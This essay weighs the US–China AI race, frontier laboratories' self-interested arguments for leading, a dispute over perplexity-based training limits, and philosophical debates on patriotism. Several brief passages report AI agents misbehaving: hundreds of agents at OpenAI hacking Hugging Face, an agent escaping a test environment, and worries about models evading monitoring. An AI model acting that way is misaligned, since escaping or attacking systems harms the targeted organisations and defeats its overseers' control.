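In June 2026, a citizen of an American ally described a similar intuition. The writer had accepted without question that the United States must beat China, and suspected that years of Western media had produced this reaction. The writer then asked which government would be more likely to stop an AI project that was becoming dangerous.

The argument for China starts from the party's worst quality, its leaders' determination to keep power. They may see a superintelligent AI as a threat to their rule. On this reasoning, someone who distrusts the party because of its hunger for control has more reason to trust it to prevent a machine from taking that control away. Some testimony supports this. In a reply to OscarD, Joseph Chu mentions an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton described meeting a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of AI takeover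 very seriously. Hinton came away thinking that China was more likely than the United States to do something about it.

The writer also found signs that China would let other goals slow its AI companies down. It was refusing Nvidia's H200 chips even though the United States had lifted a ban on selling them, and its courts had protected workers whose employers replaced them with AI. In the same year, Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. But refusing foreign chips helps Chinese chipmakers, and protecting jobs doesn't make a model safer, so neither policy shows that the party would stop a project out of fear of the AI.

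The party could fear an uncontrollable AI and still welcome a controllable one, which it could use to enforce loyalty. Local officials might hide a dangerous result from their superiors, as Soviet officials hid problems before the Chernobyl disaster. A Chinese engineer who warned the public would risk punishment, while an American whistleblower could talk to a journalist.

The writer still felt opposed to a Chinese victory but reached a much more ambivalent judgment, concluding that China would probably not win and that a Chinese win would not be much worse. The second conclusion seems too strong, since the evidence about Chinese caution is thin. The exercise was still useful because it turned a vague dislike into a question about who would stop a dangerous project and why.

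### How the yardstick decides the verdict

Much of this argument comes down to which facts people count. Each of the following measures is reasonable, and they give opposite answers.

| Measure | Country that does better | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in prison | China | Detention outside the prison system, as in Xinjiang |
| Deaths in foreign wars since 1980 | China | How far each country was able to send its forces |
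| Deaths caused by domestic policy since 1949 | United States | How much China's government has changed since Mao |
| Government censorship | United States | Pressure on speech from employers and companies |
| Freedom to move within the country | United States | Housing costs that keep people out of rich cities |
| Where migrants want to live | United States | The effect of higher wages |

The Russian emigrant tried to avoid this problem by choosing two numbers that would be hard to manipulate, how many people a government represses at home and how many it kills in foreign wars. Imprisonment was supposed to measure repression. By one participant's figures, the United States imprisons 541 of every 100,000 people and China 165. But Taiwan imprisons 236 and Japan 36, and hardly anyone thinks Taiwan is more repressive than China or six times as repressive as Japan. After a few days the emigrant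 agreed that imprisonment was a weaker signal than it had seemed.

The war figures depended on which deaths people counted. One participant used an AI model's estimate of about 400,000 to 670,000 deaths in China's wars since 1949, counting Chinese and enemy losses. The emigrant compared that estimate with deaths in American wars, including 2.5 to 4 million in Korea. But China also fought in Korea, so counting everyone who died in that war would add millions to China's total. Counting only from 1980 would remove nearly all of China's war deaths.

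Migration is similarly weak evidence about freedom. Many more Chinese people want to move to the United States than Americans to China, and one participant took this as evidence that the United States is freer. Another pointed out that Filipinos leave a flawed democracy to work in Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, because it pays better. China's household registration system, which limits rural people's access to services in cities, is more direct evidence, and the United States has nothing like it.

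People outside both countries often care most about how each treats foreigners. When an American supporter said nothing in the United States compared with China's treatment of the Uyghurs, an Indonesian pointed to the massacres that began in Indonesia in 1965. With American support, General Suharto's side killed at least 500,000 people it accused of being communists. The Indonesian concluded that American crimes against the rest of the world might be worse than China's. Indonesians did the killing, and it is hard to know how much difference American help made, but Indonesians have good reason to remember it.

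Others argued about whether intentions should count. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly. One person considered the famine a poor guide to future abuse because Mao had not set out to starve anyone. Another replied that a government that causes disasters by accident may cause more. The second view seems more relevant to AI, since many of the worst outcomes would be accidents.

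People with ties to both sides also gave mixed answers. The Australian who disliked both governments also mentioned reports that China takes organs from political prisoners, and weighed America's creativity against its inequality and murders. The person from Hong Kong thought ethnic nationalism was a greater risk in China, but worried that either country might share powerful AI with abusive allies. They had also seen people in China and the West take the benefits of their own system for granted and overlook its flaws.

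Americans' belief in universal values can support either side of the argument. In the discussion that Tomás B. started, one participant expected an American AGI to care more about foreigners because Americans believe in universal rights. Another found American values more appealing but noted that people who consider their values universal have a reason to impose them on everyone. A foreigner therefore has to decide whether she fears a power that wants to change her more than one that doesn't care about her.

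New data doesn't always settle such disputes. Wei Dai had raised belief in eternal punishment as a point against the West. David Althaus, a researcher, replied to OscarD and Dai with a survey of more than 1,000 people. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme punishment that lasts forever, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. This reversed Dai's point. Dai then noticed some absurd answers from China in the full sample of 2,980, which included careless respondents whom Althaus's team had excluded from the results. He suggested that carelessness might still be distorting the Chinese figures, which is possible with a gap this small.

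### Sceptics have motives too

People who accuse others of bias can be biased too. One participant in the discussion that Tomás B. started accused the forum of having "a conclusion first" and then looking for arguments. The same person claimed there was no bloodshed in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese troops killed hundreds of people in Beijing that June, and possibly many more, mostly in the streets around the square. This participant was doing the same thing in China's favour, though the accusation may still be true of some people on the forum.

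A dispute over forecasts shows how hard it is to identify the motive behind a mistake. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* (2025) accuses the online AI risk community of confidently underestimating China and then failing to admit it. It cites Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, who had said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones. Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation two years earlier and had since changed his mind. Others thought the forecasts had held up fairly well, because China still lacked computing power and was following American companies.

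National pride would lead people to underestimate a foreign rival. But some of these forecasters wanted to slow AI development, and the most common objection was that China would race ahead. That gave them a motive to believe that China wasn't racing, whatever they felt about America.

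## The case that companies and laboratories argue from self-interest

The forecasters' motives are mostly guesswork, but those of technology companies are easier to trace because contracts, investments and political donations leave records. Critics of the industry think commercial interests explain much of the talk about a race with China better than patriotism does. In their view, executives bring up China when it helps them win a contract or defeat a regulation, and would argue something else if they ran a different business. The critics are similarly suspicious of frontier laboratories, each of which has argued that it should be among the companies building AI because AI is dangerous.

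### How companies promoted a race with China

In January 2025, the day after he attended President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In the advertisement, he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan for doing so. It came late in a campaign that began soon after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

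Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, argues that either "we" will own AI or China and Russia will, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Companies also helped to write official advice. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress, warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI providers, which would bring such companies business. But a commission on AI needs people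 who understand AI, and many such people worked in the industry. The commission also wanted tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, which would cost its American manufacturers sales.

Companies have also used the race with China to argue against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win the Chinese government's favour. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including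 looser copyright rules for training data.

American companies that agree on the need to win disagree about how to do it, and national feeling alone can't easily explain why. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which uses chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Someone who knew only what each company sells could have predicted its position.

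People can also acquire a financial interest in a view they already hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China in AI. He then launched a hedge fund, now managing over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres. He may have invested according to what he already believed, but the fund now gives him a reason not to change his mind. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and discloses its own connection to the debate. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that influenced President Biden's policy on China, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

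Transformer also argues that the race is partly imaginary. China's most comprehensive plan for AI is about spreading applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. This is good evidence that Beijing was not racing to build AGI when the article appeared. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, since several of their chief executives say they are pursuing AGI, and it doesn't show how the Communist Party would use powerful AI.

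### Why each laboratory thinks it should be among the leaders

National feeling explains even less about the rivalry between laboratories, because that rivalry began within the West. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December, and their emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

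Musk still feared DeepMind in 2016, when he wrote that it was causing him extreme mental stress. In September 2017 two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told him that they shared his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. They added that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too.

Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that very powerful AI might arrive within a decade and that nobody knew how to make it reliably safe. It said its researchers needed to work on the most capable models because some dangers might appear only there, but acknowledged that this could also speed up the AI race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, states the founding idea more boldly, saying that Anthropic, by behaving responsibly and leading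 other companies to do the same, could make the total risk from AI lower than if it did not exist.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had registered an AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. When he launched it in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. He said he would instead build a curious, truth-seeking AI, which would therefore find humanity too interesting to destroy. He had already accused OpenAI of teaching its models to lie.

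The founders disagree about what makes AI safe, but their arguments have much the same structure:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI whether or not our company takes part.
2. The danger depends on who builds it and how.
3. A company at the frontier can influence this more than people outside it can.
4. **Our company is more careful than the rivals that would otherwise lead.**
5. Our taking part won't speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit.

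They conclude that their company should be among the leaders.

A laboratory cannot judge impartially whether it is more careful than its rivals. Its leaders know their own good intentions directly but have to infer their rivals' intentions from behavior. Many of its staff joined because they already trusted it. If they decided that a competitor was more careful, they would have to consider giving up work, money and status. At most one laboratory can be the most careful, so if several are sure that they are, most of them are wrong.

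The argument also fails without this claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a newcomer with a 10 percent chance enters. If each is equally likely to end up in front, the risk falls to 15 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds 7 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 22 percent, and the newcomer's entry has made the world less safe. If the newcomer is wrong to think it is more careful, and its risk is also 20 percent, any hurrying makes its entry harmful.

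Others dispute the assumption that someone will build the technology anyway. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. Amodei may be right that such a deal is out of reach, but his view suits a company that sells AI. When the head of a leading laboratory tells governments that a pause can't happen, he also makes them a little less likely to attempt one.

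### What insiders know

The laboratories' best reply is that careless people will build AI if all the careful ones refuse. Amodei adds that good safety practices spread to other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become interested in those practices.

Some public evidence fits his account. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within eight months. The British government was also pressing companies for such policies, so Anthropic's example can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic may also have set a bad example that other companies could follow when it dropped its promise about when it would train new models.

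To his credit, Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to get others to follow its example, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Still, anyone who argues that a company should stay near the front for the sake of safety is recommending what its investors want anyway.

Laboratory staff can also reply that they know more than their critics, because they see unreleased models, failed tests and internal disagreements. An employee who thinks her laboratory is careful may have excellent reasons, but she often can't share them with outsiders. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.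 That aim could be a good safety reason for the redactions, which also protect a commercial advantage. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material, so readers learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone.

People with inside knowledge also disagree. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both of "playing with our lives" when he resigned in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). That month Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thought Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided an incident as severe as one at OpenAI, in which hundreds of agents (AI systems that act on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face.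 新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that an open letter by a former Anthropic researcher went viral. The researcher was no longer convinced that Anthropic's existence made the world better, and worried that its insistence on leading was speeding up the whole industry.

Neither the people who resign from a company nor those who stay are a fair sample of its staff, since anyone who loses faith in a company is more likely to leave it. Former employees can have interests too. Benton was about to join METR, which would have more work if governments required independent evaluation. His testimony and Coxon's are still valuable because both speak against former employers and, in Coxon's case, against two rivals at once.

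### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits to what he calls motivated reasoning: for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He also grants that there are real reasons to stay, chiefly that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

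He nevertheless thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects the arguments that America must get ahead of China and that one American company must get ahead of another. He thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

Bengio's objection applies even to the most careful laboratory, which may still not be careful enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes that a company can be the best available and still be inadequate. An employee with good evidence that her laboratory is safer than its competitors has therefore answered only part of Bengio's case.

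It is less clear that leaving would help. If a few careful people resign, their companies can replace them with less careful ones and will hear fewer objections. If hundreds resigned at once, they might slow the companies down or alarm governments. Each employee must decide without knowing how many others will leave.

Bengio has interests of his own. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". He also says he has never been more confident that "we" are on a path to AI that stays under human control, which is close to the founders' claim that their own organisation is the careful one. LawZero has no shareholders, so he has less financial reason to hurry. But a scientist can want his project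 to succeed as much as an investor does, and outsiders should check his confidence as they would Altman's or Amodei's.

### The dispute over measuring capability

A technical argument late in 2026 is a useful test because each company published reasons outsiders could assess. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and better predictors score lower. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*.

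Pachocki wanted companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30 Altman and Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models improve by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model. Companies facing a limit on pretraining would also put more effort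 into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce AI with unintended goals.

Readers can separate these arguments from the companies' interests by asking whether each would still be convincing if the other company had made it.

OpenAI's proposed limit used loss per token, a measure that would restrict its rival Anthropic sooner unless it was adjusted. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which makes each one easier to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good models each accumulate 260 units of loss on a 100-word passage. If OpenAI's model divides the passage into 130 tokens and Anthropic's into 180, their losses per token are 2.0 and about 1.4, so Anthropic's model looks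 closer to the limit although it is no better. OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to adjust, and they were right in principle, since both models score 2.6 when loss is measured per word.

OpenAI also gave something up by sharing the figures, which Pachocki acknowledged would show competitors where the company stood. Three METR contributors, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. That finding could help rivals and alarm regulators, though it might also impress investors. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so other companies can't easily repeat the test.

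Kaplan's first objection would hold regardless of who made it. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of his reply, gives the example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Anthropic calculated the capability scores, but people with no stake in the company had reached the same conclusion before Kaplan wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted on November 30 that loss misses "at least half the picture", since OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

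His concern about gaming the measure is less settled. One commenter had raised it on the day Pachocki published, but Davidmanheim thought most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. Kaplan supported his warning about reinforcement learning with evidence that flaws in Anthropic's own training had contributed to recent incidents. Someone who only wanted to protect the company's reputation would probably have left that out.

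Both arguments have merit apart from the interests behind them, and they are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki never proposed using loss alone, and Kaplan would keep it alongside measures of how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Self-interest is easier to suspect in what each company left out or delayed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They can therefore support limits in general without accepting one that would stop OpenAI. Anthropic had proposed different measures in September, including the share of research done by AI, and published its loss curve only after OpenAI had done so. Each company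 began with numbers it already collected, which is convenient but is also what an honest company would do if it wanted to publish something quickly.

### Telling lobbying, bias and sound judgment apart

An executive who exaggerates the Chinese threat to win a contract is lobbying insincerely, while one who believes his own exaggeration has a self-serving bias. An executive who has assessed the threat correctly may give the same speech, but the three should act differently when circumstances change.

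| What to observe | Insincere lobbying | Sincere self-serving bias | Sound judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | Differ from public ones | Match public ones | Match public ones |
| The company's interests change | The message changes with them | New reasons appear for whatever now suits the company | The conclusion stays the same |
| Contrary evidence appears | The message stays the same | The speaker finds fault with the evidence | The speaker becomes less confident |
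| Safety requires giving up the lead | The company keeps the lead | The company accepts smaller costs but finds reasons to keep the lead | The company gives up the lead |

OpenAI's founders wrote of their fear of Google in private emails, so they were probably sincere, though sincerity doesn't rule out bias. A later episode looks more like lobbying. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. One official concluded that the claim was only a sales pitch.

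Anthropic's dealings with Congress are harder to interpret. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put long-standing proposals into legal language and that Amodei's ideas about slowing down were too new to include (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If those ideas were left out because they were too new, later drafts should include them.

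Brockman's political spending allows a similar check. In August 2025, he and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda". Fifteen months later, he signed OpenAI's call for limits. He may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, and if so, his spending should change too.

Both companies say that caution has already hurt their competitive position. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He considers the delay substantial because American laboratories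 are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November. Amodei also says that responsible behaviour attracts talented staff, so the company regains part of the advantage it gives up.

A harder test is whether a laboratory will say when a rival should lead instead. OpenAI came close in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project with good values, and to help it, if that project neared AGI first. However, OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival qualified, and it still competes with all its rivals.

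## The case that favouring one's own country is legitimate

OpenAI once promised to help a rival that got close to AGI first, but few people expect a country to make such a promise. Many think a government can legitimately want its own citizens to come out ahead, even if another country would use AI just as well. This preference is openly partial and doesn't rest on a factual claim that bias could have distorted.

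Much of the position's appeal comes from a comparison with family life. The political theorist William Galston's *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (Cato Unbound, 2008) challenges critics to explain why people admire parents who die for their children but not citizens who die for their country. Hardly anyone accuses a mother of bias for feeding her own children first. She doesn't need to believe they are the best children in the world to do so, but she may not take food from the neighbours' children.

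### What a patriot is loyal to

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), distinguishes patriotism from supporting a country for the ideal it serves. During the First World War, the German sociologist Max Weber backed Germany as the champion of *Kultur*, and his French counterpart Émile Durkheim backed France as the champion of civilisation. MacIntyre counts neither position as patriotic, because an ideal that gives a German a reason to support Germany gives everyone else the same reason. On his account, only the French can be patriotic about France, and they needn't think that foreigners should support it too.

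By this standard, the White House's appeal to American values and the European Commission's appeal to a "European way" aren't patriotic arguments, because they are addressed to anyone who shares those values.

MacIntyre also sets out a case for treating patriotism as a central virtue. People learn morality in the particular form their community gives it. The goods that justify moral rules, such as a certain kind of family or working life, exist only within particular communities. People also need others around them to keep them from backsliding. If this is true, a person cut off from her community would probably lose her grip on moral standards, so loyalty to it is part of morality. MacIntyre says in the lecture that the case depends on whether its premises are true, and he leaves that open, though philosophers often cite him as a champion of the view.

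The philosopher Stephen Nathanson replied in 1989 that MacIntyre's premises wouldn't support loyalty to a country even if they were true. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), he points out that a person may owe her moral education to her family, town or religion. She might also owe some of it to her employer, so a researcher who learned to take AI risk seriously at Anthropic could use MacIntyre's argument to defend loyalty to Anthropic.

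MacIntyre admits that patriotism can require people to support something that is bad for humanity. His example is Adam von Trott, a patriot who worked against Hitler from inside Germany because he wanted to remove the Nazis but save the German state. He had to appear loyal, which strengthened the regime he was plotting against. An engineer who joins a national AI project she distrusts, hoping to make it safer, takes a similar risk. MacIntyre calls patriotism "a permanent source of moral danger", though he thinks strict impartiality is dangerous too, since a country whose soldiers judged every war impartially might be unable to defend itself.

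### Partiality within limits

Nathanson defended a *moderate patriotism* meant to avoid this danger. He defined patriotism as special affection for one's country, identification with it, special concern for its well-being and willingness to make sacrifices for it. None of these requires indifference to foreigners. A moderate patriot gives her compatriots' interests extra weight, but not all the weight, and promotes them only by morally acceptable means. She could vote for subsidies to her country's chipmakers but not support hiding a dangerous flaw in a model her country exports.

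MacIntyre thinks that patriotism with such limits has too little substance, because it gives way whenever two communities need the same scarce resource. Countries compete for advanced chips in this way, since a chip in an American data centre can't also be in an Indian one. But this conflict is mild, because neither country's survival depends on a particular shipment, and a moderate patriot can bid for the chips without wronging anyone. The harder case is a moderate patriot who believes that whoever builds AGI first will rule everyone else.

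Even moderate partiality towards one's own country gives foreigners no reason to share that preference. An American who wants America to lead because it is her country has to accept that a Chinese citizen may want China to lead for the same reason. Neither is mistaken, and no evidence about courts or safety policies could settle their disagreement. If she wants Brazil to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI, she has to offer Brazilians something they want.

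### An op-ed against putting humanity first

In the 2025 op-ed *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, James Erwin of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform seems to defend partiality openly. He objects that effective altruists consider helping all mankind more important than helping their families and neighbours, and says the movement has descended into "communist slogans about the brotherhood of man".

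But most of his argument consists of factual claims. He says that effective altruists think China should win, that the rules they favour would raise costs for American businesses, and that the danger of AI killing everyone is science fiction. The first is wrong about many effective altruists. As described earlier, one of them questioned the wish for an American victory because it seemed common among the movement's Americans.

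The claim about science fiction matters most, and it doesn't depend on whom one cares about. An AI that killed everyone would kill every American, so someone who cared only about Americans but thought this had a 10 percent chance of happening would have an overwhelming reason to want strict safety rules. Erwin could be right that the danger is remote, or that badly designed rules would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. But he presents a disagreement about how dangerous AI is as a disagreement about loyalty, which may make patriotic readers feel they ought to believe the danger is small.

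### Keller's objection

Simon Keller (2005), in *Patriotism as bad faith*, argues that loyalty affects patriots' factual beliefs in just this way. If he is right, partiality is much harder to separate from bias than its defenders suppose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one of his critics reconstruct it, the argument runs as follows:

1. A patriot is loyal to her country because it is hers. If a neighbouring country turned out to have more of the qualities she admires, she wouldn't transfer her loyalty.
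2. Patriotism nevertheless involves approval. A son can love his father while thinking badly of him, but someone who considered her country completely rotten would not be a patriot, even if she still loved it.
3. A patriot therefore needs to believe that her country has real merits, by standards that don't depend on its being hers.
4. This need gives her a motive to find those merits whatever the evidence shows, so she treats evidence about her own country differently from evidence about others.
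5. She can't admit this to herself and remain a patriot, because merits that she sees only out of loyalty would not justify her pride.

Keller calls the result *bad faith*, a kind of self-deception. In *Against patriotism* (2009), he admits to something similar as a supporter of Geelong, an Australian football club. When the umpire rules against Geelong, he probably believes the ruling is wrong, although the umpire is beside the play and Keller is far away in the stands.

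An American proud of her country's courts might react in the same way to V-Dem's finding that American democracy declined sharply in 2025. She might suspect the experts of disliking the president, yet never wonder whether the experts who gave China 0.04 disliked the Communist Party. A Chinese patriot might distrust only the Chinese score. Both could sincerely say they were just being careful about evidence.

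### Patriots who can face the facts

One reply is that a patriot can love her country simply because it is her home. Since she claims no merits for it, she has no reason to resist evidence that it lacks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this as a kind of patriotism, but quotes J.G. Zimmermann's remark that love of country is often no more than "the love of an ass for its stall". Such a patriot can want her country to lead in AI without deceiving herself, but she can't also claim that the rest of the world would benefit.

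Eamonn Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, offers a more attractive version of patriotism. He distinguishes loving a state from loving a people, and describes Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the authorities tortured in Tehran's Evin prison. She consoled herself with the thought that she would still have Iran if she survived. Callan argues that the best justification for this love is the worth of Iranians' lives and a reasonable hope that they can build just institutions. Love justified this way doesn't depend on a flattering view of Iran's record, so bad news about that record threatens it less.

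Victoria Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that a people can be separated so neatly from its government, because many unjust governments have wide popular support. Hope can also turn into a refusal to face facts. But she thinks honest patriots exist, and takes an example from Callan. The American poet Anthony Hecht fought in the Second World War and saw machine-gunners in his company kill a group of German women and children who were trying to surrender. His comrades spent the day making excuses. Hecht lost all his patriotism, and Costa takes this as a sign that it had been honest, though fragile.

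Costa also thinks critics can be too quick to diagnose bad faith. People, including scientists, normally interpret surprising evidence in light of what they already believe. Costa would call this bad faith only when someone does it so persistently that almost nothing could change their mind. By that standard, the American who doubts one V-Dem report may be reasonable, but she probably isn't if she also dismisses Freedom House, court records and the testimony of officials she used to trust.

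Keller identifies a real pressure on patriots, but Hecht's case shows that some can resist it. The argument can't show how many do, because that depends on how people judge evidence in practice.

### Whether citizens owe their country the benefit of the doubt

A bolder defence of patriots would accept that loyalty biases their beliefs but deny that this is always a fault. The philosopher Sarah Stroud argued in 2006 that good friends have a similar bias. Suppose someone tells you that your friend Sam slept with a person and then cruelly ignored their calls. A good friend would look for a kinder explanation, question the source or treat the incident as out of character. Stroud thinks that friendship can therefore conflict with ordinary standards of evidence, although a good friend need not deny undeniable facts.

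Other philosophers reply that the conflict is mostly an illusion, because you know Sam better than a stranger does and so may have good evidence that the story is misleading. This reply helps patriots less, because although people usually know more about their own country than about others, some of that knowledge comes from schools and politicians with reasons to flatter the country.

The comparison with friendship also fails for a more practical reason. Confidence in a friend can encourage her, and a mistake about her usually harms few people. An official who gives a national laboratory the benefit of the doubt about a failed safety test could put millions of compatriots in danger. Callan cites an account of young American soldiers in the Second World War who believed that their tanks were the best in the world, when German tanks seriously outgunned them and loyalty did nothing to improve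 their own. People who depend on their own side's equipment or AI safeguards need to know the faults more urgently than a neutral observer does.

### What a government owes to foreigners

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Robert Goodin (1988) points out that governments must help their own citizens more than foreigners, but in some ways must also be more careful not to harm foreigners. Discussions of patriotism often overlook this. A government may conscript its citizens, dam a river that supplies them or let a factory pollute their air, but international law forbids it to do the same to people across the border. American law limited the liability of nuclear plant operators to $560 million, but Goodin argues that this limit would not have applied to Canadians if a reactor near Detroit had melted down. He treats long-established law as a rough guide to what people believe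 is right.

Goodin considers the idea that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. This would explain why the club may not burden outsiders. But such a club would exclude severely disabled citizens who could never contribute as much as they received, and would admit foreign workers who contributed a lot. Goodin thinks instead that everyone has duties to everyone, and that dividing up the work is more efficient. A hospital gives each patient a particular doctor because patients would do badly if every doctor spent a few minutes on each of them. Citizenship similarly gives each person a government to look after her.

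This argument justifies favouring compatriots only if everyone has a competent protector. When someone's government can't or won't protect them, other governments share that responsibility, and they may not press their own citizens' claims strongly at that person's expense. Goodin thought the existing system so imperfect that giving priority to compatriots was often wrong.

AI makes this condition harder to meet. Kenya's government, for example, has little power to stop an American or Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model. Goodin's argument is also awkward for Americans who say that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't serve the Chinese people. If they are right, Chinese citizens lack a reliable protector, and other governments, including the American one, have more responsibility for them.

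The Russian emigrant who complained about Anthropic's stand against mass *domestic* surveillance was asking for this kind of protection. Singling out domestic surveillance can be justified impartially, because a government can arrest the people it rules much more easily than people abroad, which usually makes spying on its own citizens more dangerous. A ban on domestic surveillance in every country would protect nearly everyone from the government they have most reason to fear.

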